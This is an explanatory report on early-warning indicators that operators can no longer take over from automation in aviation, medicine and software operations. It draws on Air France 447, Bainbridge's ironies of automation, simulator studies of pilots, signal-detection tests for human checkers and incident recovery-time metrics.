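# Early-warning indicators that human competence has fallen behind automation in safety-critical systems

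## How people lose the ability to take over from automation

Automation does much of the routine work of flying airliners, running power stations and chemical plants, and operating large computer services, and a growing share of the work in clinics. People remain largely to watch, and to step in when the automation fails or a situation arises that its designers did not plan for. The competence gap is the difference between what these people must be able to do at that moment and what they can actually do. An early-warning indicator is a measure that should change while the gap is growing, before anyone gets hurt.

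### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators from the BEA, the French air accident authority, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years later and could then reconstruct the last minutes nearly second by second. They published their account in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

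Until 02:10 UTC, the autopilot held the aircraft's altitude and course at about 35,000 feet, the auto-thrust set the engine power, and the flight-control computers kept the wings below the angle at which they stall and lose lift. Then ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot and auto-thrust disconnected, and the controls switched to a backup mode without stall protection. The captain was resting, so his two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and in some turbulence, near the upper limit of what the aircraft can do, without a reliable speed display.

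The task was modest in principle. In the reserve mode the aircraft nearly holds level flight by itself, so the pilot needed only moderate corrections to keep the wings level, and a published procedure covered the loss of airspeed readings. The pilot flying instead moved the stick all the way left and right and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague correctly called out that they had lost the speed readings, but neither man called for the procedure for that fault. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and left its flight envelope (the range of speeds, heights and angles in which it can fly) in under a minute. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The original fault lasted about a minute, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds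 after the autopilot disconnected.

The BEA counted the pilots' inputs among the events that led to the crash, but focused mainly on why two qualified pilots had made them. Neither had trained at high altitude in manual handling or in the lost-airspeed procedure. They had practiced stalls in a simulator at around 10,000 feet, where trainees expect the warning and have the response ready. No cockpit message identified the disagreement between the airspeed readings. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as spurious. The investigators' broadest conclusion was that airline safety rested on the assumption that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, and that failure at the first step made the second impossible.

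In 2023 a French lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus over the crash. In May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and found that the crew had not been prepared enough for so complex a failure, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Airbus said it would appeal. Prosecutors had focused on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026). A verdict on legal responsibility can't establish how much more training would have been enough.

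### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), published twenty-six years before the crash, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a general reason to expect accidents like it. The five-page paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks, and its argument is based on other people's studies, not a new experiment.

Designers may regard operators as unreliable and so automate every task they can specify. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the rare and awkward cases, and with monitoring the machine.

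Operators need practice to keep both their manual skill and their knowledge of the process. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill, especially the timing, fades without use, so a good operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice again. Knowledge also fades, because people recall what they use often. They come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for that experience.

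When something breaks, operators have to take over. The process is probably misbehaving, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than average, but they are likely to be neither. Clumsy corrections add to their work and make it hard to tell whether a swinging needle means a fault in the plant or their own mistake. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which need operators least often, may need the largest investment in training them.

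Much of this fits Air France 447 well. The BEA found that the pilot's roll inputs were large enough to keep the rolling going. The airline's manual devoted 38 pages to the physics of high-altitude flight, but the investigators took the climb as a likely sign that the crew had not absorbed the theory. The crew had never practised manual flight at cruising altitude, however, so "lost skill" does not quite describe their case. Bainbridge reported a related concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, a workforce can develop a competence gap through retirement alone, without any individual getting worse, and a test that compares each person with their own earlier score will miss it. Researchers have since run experiments on pilots and clinicians to measure how fast skill fades in those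 who once had it.

### Three problems that look alike

An operator may fail to take over from automation because they have lost the skill, because they have the skill but don't know what is going on, or because they are following the machine when they should overrule it. These failures look much the same to an observer, who sees an alarm, a delay and a wrong action in each case.

Most of Bainbridge's argument is about skills that people have lost or never acquired. Someone who lacks the skill to take over fails even with plenty of time and a full briefing.

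An operator who is out of the loop lacks current knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that an operator in manual control keeps in his head a set of predictions and decisions about the process, which takes time to build up. Some operators came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this. The captain of flight 447 had almost 11,000 flying hours. When he returned to the cockpit, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was near the altitude at which he had left it but falling at some 10,000 feet a minute, and his colleagues told him that they did not understand what was happening. The BEA judged that it was very difficult for him to diagnose the problem in those conditions. More practice at stall recovery might not have helped him, because he did not know that the aircraft was in a stall.

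Automation bias is the habit of accepting what a machine indicates without checking it. The A330's flight director is a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot what attitude to fly. During the emergency the bars vanished and reappeared several times, and just before the long stall warning they reappeared with a nose-up command. The BEA thought the pilot probably tried to follow them. Nobody called for the procedure that includes switching them off. Yet the same crew ignored the stall warning, which was correct. The problem was more that they trusted the wrong instrument than that they trusted automation too much in general, and an indicator based only on asking people how far they trust automation would not have caught it.

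It is also hard to say how much operators should defer to the computer. Bainbridge called the monitor's job impossible and asked on what basis an operator could reject a computer's decision if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator.

The practical reason for distinguishing skill loss, the out-of-the-loop problem and automation bias is that a single test will not detect all three. If a pilot is briefed thoroughly and given a minute to look round, the test will not show the out-of-the-loop problem. If the automation is switched off before the test starts, it will not show automation bias either, because the pilot has nothing to defer to. Such a test gives a fairly clean measure of skill, but it poorly predicts what the pilot will do when the autopilot disconnects without warning at two in the morning.

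### When the job gets harder and the people stay the same

The competence gap also widens when people keep their skills but the system grows more complicated. If ten functions can each be either working or lost, there are 1,024 possible combinations, more than anyone rehearses.

The A330 has several reserve modes, and the message announcing the one that flight 447 was in reads as if all the protections had gone, although some may remain. On a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull on the controls as the aircraft approaches a stall, and feeling that pull warns him. In flight 447's mode, an aircraft with too little thrust can slow into a stall without the pilot touching the stick. The BEA thought that the lack of this cue could have contributed to the pilot's failure to recognise the stall. Even a pilot with excellent habits from older aircraft would not have had the cue.

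An airline that gives its pilots the same handling test for ten years may see steady good scores while the gap between their skills and what the aircraft demands doubles, because the test measures them against the aircraft of ten years ago. The airline has to revise the test whenever the system changes, but then the new scores can't be compared with the old ones.

### Why good routine results hide the gap

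Brittleness means performing well in familiar conditions but failing abruptly just outside them. For example, the co-pilots had practised handling a stall at low altitude, in an exercise announced in advance, but did not recognise an unexpected stall at 38,000 feet.

Routine work does not reveal that people have lost the ability to take over, because the automation is doing the part they can no longer do. The automation can also hide an approaching failure. An automatic controller that keeps correcting for a slow fault holds the readings near normal, and Bainbridge pointed out that the trend may become visible only once it is beyond control.

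Personnel records do not help much either. Everyone in the cockpit of flight 447 held valid licences and ratings, and both co-pilots had done a lost-airspeed exercise in the simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, but these included only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, and most of the remaining time was probably cruise with the autopilot on.

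Accident rates are an even worse indicator, because improvements in automation can hide a decline in crews' skill. Excluding accidents unrelated to a takeover, accidents per flight equal q × (1 − h), where q is how often per flight the automation stops working and the crew must take over, and h is the share of those cases in which the crew recovers. Suppose the automation stops working once in 100,000 flights and crews recover 95% of the time. That makes one accident in two million flights. If crews declined until they recovered only half the time, while engineers made the automation ten times more reliable, the rate would still be one accident in two million flights.

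Passengers are as safe as before only while the failures stay rare. If a new route, unusual seasonal weather or a shared software fault brings the failure rate back up to one in 100,000, accidents rise tenfold, and no one can retrain the crews in time.

Hence the interest in leading indicators, measures meant to change before harm occurs. The share of crews who cope with an unannounced loss of airspeed at simulated cruising altitude would be one. A lagging indicator counts harm or loss of control that has already happened, such as loss-of-control accidents per million flights. Safety researchers argue about how cleanly real measures divide this way, but the definitions are good enough to start with. Four kinds of leading indicator have been candidates for showing a competence gap:

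- People fail realistic cases when the automation is off or unavailable.
- The system, or the people running it, take longer to get back to safe, stable operation after a disturbance.
- The automation does things that nobody on duty can predict or correctly explain.
- The wording of incident reports changes, with more signs of surprise and confusion.

All four assume that the measure tracks the competence gap, that a wider gap makes recovery worse, and that poor recovery causes accidents. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true. A simulator score may reflect how well crews know the scenario rather than the size of the gap. Operators may have lost the skill to stabilise a plant, but if the plant shuts itself down safely without them, the gap hardly affects recovery. Recovery may also be slow in a system with so much margin that the delay does no harm.

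Air France 447 supports the third claim about as firmly as an investigation of one accident can. It supports the second less firmly, because bad displays, surprise and an unclear division of work were present as well as the missing training. The earlier incidents count against the second claim, because crews who disregarded brief stall warnings came to no harm as long as they held their speed, attitude and thrust. The accident offers only a warning about the first claim, since the records that existed looked fine.

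Each of the three claims needs its own evidence, and moderate evidence for all three may still provide only weak support overall. In the simplest case, where every relation is linear and the indicator is related to accidents only through the chain, the correlations multiply. Three correlations of 0.5 therefore give a correlation of 0.125 between the indicator and accidents.

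## Testing whether people can still do the work without the automation

The most direct way to measure a competence gap is to take the automation away and see how people do. Such a test can still miss the gap. Both co-pilots of Air France flight 447 had done a lost-airspeed exercise in the simulator, but the airline got no warning from it. A test's usefulness depends on what the testers withhold, which cases they choose and what they count.

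Asking people about their own skills is easier than testing them, and the answers have some value. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) surveyed 66 airline pilots, and 77% said that their hand-flying had got worse. But people can know that a skill has faded without knowing how far. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) cite an earlier experiment in which pilots rated their own flying more highly than their simulator results justified. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) suspect that professionals who work with AI assistants will find it even harder to judge their own decline. A surgeon who has stopped operating knows that she is out of practice,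 but one whose assistant supplies part of the judgement may not notice, because her operations still succeed. Their argument is theoretical, and they present no new data.

### Turning a design assumption into a check

A safety analysis usually includes the designers' assumptions about people, such as that the operator will notice a falling tank level within ten minutes. Nancy Leveson, a systems-safety engineer at MIT, proposed basing leading indicators on these assumptions. Engineers list what must be true for the system to stay safe, work out how each assumption could become false, and attach a check to it. A failed check is a warning even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

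The BEA found that airline safety relies on the assumption that a crew will steady the aircraft before diagnosing a fault. This is too vague for any crew to fail. An airline could, for example, test whether a crew that unexpectedly loses its airspeed readings at cruising altitude stays within 300 feet of its assigned height and calls for the right procedure within a minute. These numbers are only illustrative, and timing people's responses raises other problems, but the airline could count how many crews pass.

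Airliners carry duplicate instruments, which help only if pilots compare them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) in effect tested whether they do. In a Boeing 747 simulator, the researchers gave each of 16 pilots a faulty altimeter while the others in the cockpit read correctly. Eleven pilots visibly compared the altimeters. The other five all strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height.

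This method misses any assumption that nobody writes down. Before 2009, an engineer could easily have left "the crew will believe the stall warning" off the list because it seemed too obvious.

### The procedure

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, set out a protocol for work in which people check something for errors alongside an automated checker. They offer it as a proposal and haven't validated it. With small changes it also suits takeover tasks:

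1. Name the error or the takeover task, how soon people must deal with it, and what information they would still have if the automation failed.
2. Set the required performance before anyone sits the test. An organisation might ask people to catch 90% of faulty cases while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of sound ones.
3. Withhold what the imagined failure would take away, and nothing else. Casner's team left most of the 747's instruments working but secretly disabled the system that alerts pilots to faults in them.
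4. Use cases that people have not seen before, with answers that independent experts have settled. Where real errors are too rare, plant known errors in cases that someone has already verified, which testers call seeding.
5. Count false alarms as well as misses. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.
6. Repeat the test with fresh cases of similar difficulty, and log how much unaided practice people had in between.

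Choosing the test cases causes the most trouble. Cases seeded with errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error the testers thought to plant. The cases should also resemble those people would face in a real failure. If an automated checker fails because the work has drifted outside the conditions its makers validated it for, people will face unfamiliar cases, and testing them on last year's routine work will overstate how prepared they are.

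### Separating skill from caution

Such a test measures a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and people can improve either one by worsening the other. Suppose faulty cases arouse more suspicion in a reviewer than sound ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer then has to choose how suspicious to be before objecting. A nervous reviewer objects at a lower level of suspicion, which catches more errors and raises more false alarms, without being any better at telling faulty cases from sound ones.

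Gan and Gan use a standard measure from signal detection theory to deal with this:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the percentage of faulty cases that the reviewer detects. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(5%) is −1.645 and z(90%) is 1.282. The result, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by faulty cases and the average aroused by sound ones, measured in standard deviations. In the model, d′ stays the same however suspicious a case must seem before the reviewer flags it.

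The worked example is an imaginary organisation whose staff review cases with the help of an automated checker. Every figure comes from the model, not from tests of real reviewers.

| Condition, at 5% false alarms | Detection rate | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the checker | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Staff with the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| Target for staff without the checker | 90.0% | 2.926 | 8.56 |

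For the unaided staff, d′ is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. If they accepted a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, they would catch 78.9% of errors instead of 50%, with the same d′. A manager who tracked only the detection rate might conclude that training had worked, when the staff had only become more willing to object.

Evidence from independent sources adds up in squared units, so the last column can be used to separate each source's contribution. The checker contributes 8.96 − 2.71, or 6.25. Of the 2.71 that the staff supply, people without the specialist training would manage 0.25, so expertise accounts for 2.46. The 90% target needs expertise of 8.31, about 3.4 times what the organisation has. It may not be obvious from a shortfall of 40 percentage points in detection that expertise needs to more than triple, and a training budget based on the percentages would probably be far too small.

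Testing the checker by itself on the same cases adds a third score, which can help reveal a loss that an unaided test cannot detect. If people use the checker's evidence fully, and it doesn't overlap with their own, their squared score with the checker should equal their squared unaided score plus the checker's squared score. Suppose the squared score with the checker is 7 instead of the expected 8.96. At a 5% false-alarm rate, staff would be catching about 84% of errors with the checker when they could be catching 91%. Some of that loss may be automation bias, with people dropping sound objections because the checker raised none. Some may come from overlap between what the people and the checker can detect, or from the detail lost when a checker gives only a pass or a fail. These causes can't be separated using the score alone. Regular tests of the checker on current work would also reveal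 a decline in its performance before anyone declares a failure.

Gan and Gan also use the model to show why an organisation might knowingly let the gap open. While the checker works, a better checker makes each extra unit of human skill less valuable, so an organisation that weighs costs sensibly pays for less practice. This happens in the model even though nobody is careless or passes the harm on to others. In their simulation, moving from the weakest of three checkers to the strongest raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. After a long spell without trouble, the same change lowers detection at the moment the checker fails from 75.0% to 21.5%. Averaged over good and bad periods, the organisation with the strongest checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8% against 15.0% with the weakest.

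How far this applies to a real workplace depends on whether the machine replaces human judgement or makes it more valuable. A scanner whose images only an expert can read may encourage an employer to keep its experts. The formula is valid only if suspicion varies as much among sound cases as among faulty ones. Otherwise, testers need a different index.

### How much a test can resolve

A test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, all with settled answers, is large for most workplaces, but its results are still imprecise. In this example, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.15 to 2.13. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that range corresponds to staff catching between 31% and 69% of errors.

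Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, because a 5% false-alarm rate yields only about five false alarms in a hundred of them. Raising the number of sound cases to 400 cuts the standard error to 0.16, and the extra cases are usually easy to find.

The smaller test has a standard error of about 0.8 in squared units, so it can easily distinguish the organisation's 2.71 from the 8.56 it needs. It can't detect the loss of 0.37, about 15% of the staff's expertise, that the simulation allows in a single period without practice. By the same approximation, two tests would each need roughly 3,700 cases of each kind to have even a 50% chance of detecting a loss that small. An unaided test of practical size is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether people fall far short of a requirement, but a poor way to catch a slow decline from one year to the next.

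Longer intervals between tests make a loss of skill easier to detect because the loss has time to grow. Pooling results across a team also helps, but it could hide one reviewer who has lost the skill entirely. Noise also weakens the correlation between one score and the next, so skill can seem to fade faster than it does. Gan and Gan's remedy is to score two halves of each test separately and use one half to correct for the noise in the other.

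### What tests of pilots have found

Researchers have done most of this work on pilots, for whom approved simulators already existed. Casner's 16 volunteers averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, and each spent about five hours in the experiment. A colleague in the other seat carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice. During the arrival, the pilots missed 13 of 144 course, height and speed targets when flying by hand on the basic instruments and 5 of 144 when using the autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant.

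The thinking skills needed for manual flight had held up much less well. With the flight management computer unavailable, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised. Seven misjudged where a pilot must climb away if the runway isn't visible, six then flew the wrong heading, and three went below the published minimum height. Only one pilot finished the exercise without an error.

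The researchers also introduced three instrument faults. The pilots said that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases and diagnosed the fault in 37. A test that scored only whether they noticed a problem would have given them 98%. One fault, similar to the one on flight 447, was a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong, and 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set the warning off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better.

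The study tested the pilots only once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who had kept in practice. To infer that the skills had faded, the researchers relied on the pilots' own accounts of having once learned them. Pilots whose minds wandered more often during the session made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56), but with 16 pilots the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

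Ebbatson's larger study looked for a link between practice and hand-flying skill. His 66 pilots flew Boeing 737s for a British low-fare airline, and each stayed in the simulator for an extra half-hour after the annual licence check. They flew an instrument approach by hand in a crosswind with one engine shut down, and then had to abandon the landing. All of them had just passed the check, yet the examiner rated 22% of them only tolerable on this exercise, meaning safe enough but not an example for others to follow. A second examiner, who watched 16 of the flights, almost always agreed with the ratings.

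Total flying hours did not predict any measure of performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier airspeed on the approach. The number of those approaches ranged from none to ten, and its correlation with steadier airspeed was 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between pilots. Recent practice was significantly related to 12 of Ebbatson's 74 measures. If he tested all 74, about four would have reached significance by chance, so the general pattern is more convincing than any single result. A 2010 article by Ebbatson and three colleagues in *Ergonomics* reports the same link between recent flying and manual control.

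Haslbeck and colleagues tested pilots whom an airline had rostered for the simulator as part of their normal duty, to avoid relying on volunteers who were keen on flying by hand. In the scripted scenario, the autopilot failed during an early-morning approach to Munich. Nine of the 57 pilots strayed further from the ideal path than a licence test allows: seven of the 27 long-haul captains and two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the past month, while the first officers averaged 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings.

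In the pass-or-fail results, a gap as large as the one between the captains and first officers would arise by chance about 7% of the time. For the continuous record of how far each pilot strayed, that probability was below one in a thousand. An indicator should therefore keep the raw deviations as well as the pass-or-fail results. But the captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, and their latest simulator sessions had focused on decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying.

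Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, removed part of that confusion by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, split equally among long-haul and short-haul captains and first officers. Fleet was the best predictor of performance, and recent practice mattered more than total hours or time since flight school. But long-haul and short-haul pilots differ in more than practice, and none of these studies tested the same pilots before and after a change in how much they flew by hand. The studies are fairly good evidence that recent practice maintains the physical skills of flying. The evidence that the mental skills fade faster comes from fewer pilots, although those skills mattered more on flight 447.

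### The colonoscopy result

In medicine, a 2025 observational study of several centres by Budzyń and colleagues comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. It looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. Gan and Gan report that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI-assisted detection and in 22.4% afterwards. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) interpret the drop as a possible sign of dependence on the aid and consider it large enough to affect patients' risk of cancer between screenings.

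The figure depends on both the doctors' skill and the number of patients who had adenomas. It can't be turned into a hit rate, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of 21%, could mean that doctors found a fifth fewer of the growths present or that a fifth fewer patients had any. Once a clinic has AI, the patients whom doctors examine without it may no longer be typical. Doctors may also try less hard without the aid, which would harm patients as much as lost skill but call for a different remedy. Gan and Gan consider the study the closest evidence available but say that its design cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients.

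A seeded test would settle part of this. Doctors could watch recordings in which experts have already marked every adenoma, mixed with clean recordings, before they start using the AI and at intervals afterwards. This would keep the mix of patients constant and yield a proper d′, although it would not test how well a doctor steers the instrument. Gan and Gan propose introducing the tool to different teams in random order and repeatedly testing everyone without it. Teams still waiting for the tool would show whether performance would have declined anyway. Separately randomizing who gets extra training could show whether practice prevents the decline.

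Without such a trial, the direct evidence on AI and lost skill is thin. Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, reviewed literature up to August 2025 and found 35 sources on workers' skills deteriorating through dependence on AI, of which only nine were primary research.

### Counting practice or testing ability

Many regulators require a minimum amount of recent practice. Gan and Gan summarise the American rules as of September 2026. A reactor operator keeps an active licence by working at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter, and one who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days.

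A practice count costs little and needs no judgement by an examiner. It can also give early warning, since practice usually drops before skill does. But it is a good indicator only if the logged practice maintains the skill, and a shift spent watching a steady reactor may do little to maintain the skill of handling an unsteady one. Haslbeck's long-haul captains were making about ten landings per 90 days, more than three times the American minimum, and a quarter of them still flew outside licence limits.

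Besides requiring shifts, the reactor rules require every licensed operator to take an operating test each year and to practise specified abnormal events annually, in a simulator where necessary. Combining a practice minimum with a test covers some of the weaknesses of each, because the test shows whether the minimum is high enough and the practice log helps to explain a bad result. Gan and Gan suggest the same combination for people who check automated work, with supervised practice for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would derive the minimum from the required detection rate and add a margin so that checkers stay skilled enough until retraining takes effect.

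Airline regulation in the United States shows what happens when a regulator doesn't track how often pilots fly by hand. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in normal operations and training. Three years later the Transportation Department's Inspector General reported that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots who use automation keep up their manual flying, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand. The FAA therefore could not tell whether airlines had followed its advice, let alone whether it had worked. In 2026 Gan and Gan still describe the regulator as having encouraged practice without measuring it. Ong and colleagues likewise say that aviation encourages hand-flying on quiet, fair-weather flights. By their account, European rules require 48 hours of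 simulator time every three years, but hours of training don't measure skill.

### How tests mislead

Staff who are tested on the same few scenarios every year learn those scenarios. Casner's team suspects that instrument practice didn't help their volunteers for a similar reason, because airline training covers a handful of familiar faults. Crews may also hear about a simulator test from others who have already taken it. Rising scores on an unchanged test may therefore mean only that people know the test better.

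Forewarning inflates test results even when the cases are new. Ebbatson's pilots knew they would fly by hand, with one engine already shut down and the autopilot unavailable. They had time to brief and to get the feel of the aircraft before the exercise began. He notes that pilots probably perform better in a simulator test than on a real flight. His result is therefore something like an upper limit on how well pilots would perform if surprised.

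Ong and colleagues propose unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI for clinicians who use it routinely. These would more closely resemble a real, unexpected loss of the AI, but if they involve live patients, a clinician whose skills have declined could harm someone. A hospital can reduce this risk by having a second doctor, with the AI, read every case before anyone acts on it, or by mixing old cases with known answers into the day's work. Ong and colleagues also suggest tracking how often clinicians agree with the AI, as a sign of over-reliance. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, since good clinicians with a good system will agree with it nearly all the time. Measuring agreement on cases where the AI is known to be wrong would be much more informative.

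A test can also have the wrong proportion of errors. If half the cases are faulty, reviewers soon learn to be suspicious, whereas in real work the proportion may be one in a thousand. The d′ measure corrects for changes in how readily people object, but not for the closer attention they give when they expect errors.

The choice of people to test matters as much as the choice of test cases. Haslbeck's team picked pilots at random rather than asking for volunteers, because they expected skilled pilots to be more likely to volunteer. But two of the captains they picked reported sick, and volunteers replaced them. Ebbatson's sample included nobody who had failed the licence check.

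Some of these errors make the people tested look less competent than they are. Casner's volunteers flew without help from a co-pilot, at an airport that was new to most of them, using a navigation method their airlines had effectively abandoned. A normal crew of two might have caught many of the mistakes. If an aircraft has enough backup systems that its crew will almost never have to navigate by radio beacon, poor scores on that task show a lost skill but not necessarily a competence gap. An airline that trained hard to raise those scores might take simulator time away from preparing pilots for the faults they will actually face.

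## Measuring how long people take to recover from failures

An unaided test can show that a crew found the right answer but not whether they found it in time. People who are losing a skill may still complete the task, but take longer to find the answer and correct more of their own mistakes. Recovery time, measured from the disturbance to the return of safe, stable operation, should reflect this delay.

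Much of the statistical argument about recovery time comes from companies that run software services, because they have hundreds of incidents to count. Most of these services are not safety-critical, and an outage at a video site, for example, injures nobody. The companies' data are good evidence of how recovery time behaves as a measure, but they don't reliably indicate how dangerous a slow recovery is in a cockpit or an operating theatre.

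### The parts of a recovery

A single figure for recovery time mixes the work of people with the work of equipment, so it helps to time five phases separately.

| Phase | Ends when | Human competence involved | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone on duty shows that they know of a problem | Watching the right readings, noticing a drift | Alarm design, number of people on shift |
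| Diagnosis | Someone correctly names the fault | Knowledge of the system | Quality of displays and logs, access to a specialist |
| Decision | The team commits to a response | Judgement, knowledge of procedures | Waiting for a manager's approval |
| Action | The team completes the last necessary step | Manual skill | Travel, tools, restart times |
| Return to stability | Readings stay within limits for an agreed period | Smooth control without overcorrection | Physics of the process, backlog of work |

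Diagnosis time is probably the best guide to a competence gap, though staffing affects it too. An incident may last four hours instead of 20 minutes because nobody with one relevant piece of knowledge happened to be around, according to *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025), a post on the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity. The return to stability is often the stage of recovery that depends least on people. As some systems near a loss of stability, they settle more slowly after any small disturbance (critical slowing down), however good their operators are.

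The phases can overlap or come in a different order. Pilots should steady the aircraft before they diagnose the failure, so an airline would time the steadying separately. It would also have to choose the end point of the recovery carefully. On Air France flight 447, timing the recovery only until the airspeed readings came back would have produced a short recovery time, even though the aircraft was then entering the stall that led to the crash.

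Hospitals and automated cars also require a choice about what counts as recovery. When a hospital's record system goes down, the computer department's recovery ends when the system is running again, while the wards' recovery ends when nurses are safely giving drugs from paper charts. The computer department could get faster every year while the nurses forget how to use the charts. When an automated car asks its driver to take over, the driver doesn't have to detect the problem. But the driver may grab the wheel within two seconds and then swerve, so the time to first touch is a poor substitute for the time to steady control.

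### Timing real incidents

The clock should start when the equipment's own records first show the disturbance. If it starts when somebody opens an incident ticket, a team that becomes an hour slower to notice faults will record the same recovery time as before.

Courtney Nash started the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection of software incident reports. In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash calls durations "gray data" because it is often unclear when an incident began and ended, and only some systems log the times automatically. A recorded duration can even be negative. Two reviewers can at least find out how far they disagree if they time each phase independently from logs, recordings and chat messages, using rules they wrote beforehand.

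The number of people a recovery took is also worth logging. Nash suggests counting the people and teams who worked on an incident and noting whether executives had to get involved. She proposes this as a guide to the incident's scale and intensity, but it can also help reveal a loss of competence. If a fault that one engineer used to fix in half an hour now takes six engineers half an hour, the recovery time is unchanged, but the engineers probably know less about the system.

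If managers reward short recoveries, the recorded times may become unreliable. De Vesine and Luck, of the monitoring company Datadog, warn that average recovery time produces perverse incentives as well as spurious findings. A team under pressure can declare an incident over early, or log one long incident as three short ones.

### Timing unannounced drills

In a drill, the organisers know exactly when the fault began because they caused it, and they can give every crew the same fault. They should introduce it during an otherwise ordinary simulator session or in a test copy of the service, remove the automation without warning, and leave the crew to notice. Briefing the crew beforehand would shorten the detection phase to almost nothing. If the drill runs on a live system, a second team has to stand ready to restore the automation.

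Some crews will not recover at all, and leaving them out distorts the average recovery time. Suppose ten crews have 20 minutes to stabilise a simulated plant. In the first year, nine succeed, taking eight minutes on average. Two years later, only six succeed, taking seven minutes on average. The average has improved even though the number of failures has risen from one to four. The organisers should therefore report the share of all crews that had recovered after five, ten and 20 minutes.

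Tests of recovery speed also need to measure whether people respond correctly. The pilot flying on flight 447 reacted within seconds, but his reaction was the problem. A drill that rewards the fastest first action would teach people to act quickly even when the action is wrong.

Occupational Health & Safety's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a trade magazine, recommends rehearsing with the AI unavailable and the data incomplete. It also asks leaders how well their organisation would recover if its AI safety systems were gone for thirty days. The article offers no measurements, but a few timed drills would be an inexpensive way to start answering that question.

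### Why average recovery time could not show improvement

Many companies skip the phases and the drills and instead track mean time to resolve (MTTR), the average duration of their incidents. The measure came from manufacturing, where the same part breaks in the same way and takes a predictable time to repair. Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, checked whether it works for software in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), using Google's own incidents and others from companies' public status pages. (SRE, site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping software services running.) Nash's slides for *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022) reproduce Davidovič's charts for three unnamed companies, which had 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents.

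He then ran a simulation in which he knew the right answer:

1. Split a company's incidents at random into two groups.
2. Shorten every incident in one group by 10%, as if the company had bought a product that really worked.
3. Compare the average durations of the two groups.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the comparison reveals the improvement.

The groups held between about 50 and 300 incidents. In about a third of the runs, the average was longer in the group with the shortened incidents. In others, the improvement looked much bigger than it was. Nash (2022) describes this outcome in *Rethinking Reliability*, and her team reproduced it with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. Davidovič also ran the simulation without shortening any incidents, and many runs still showed a large increase or decrease.

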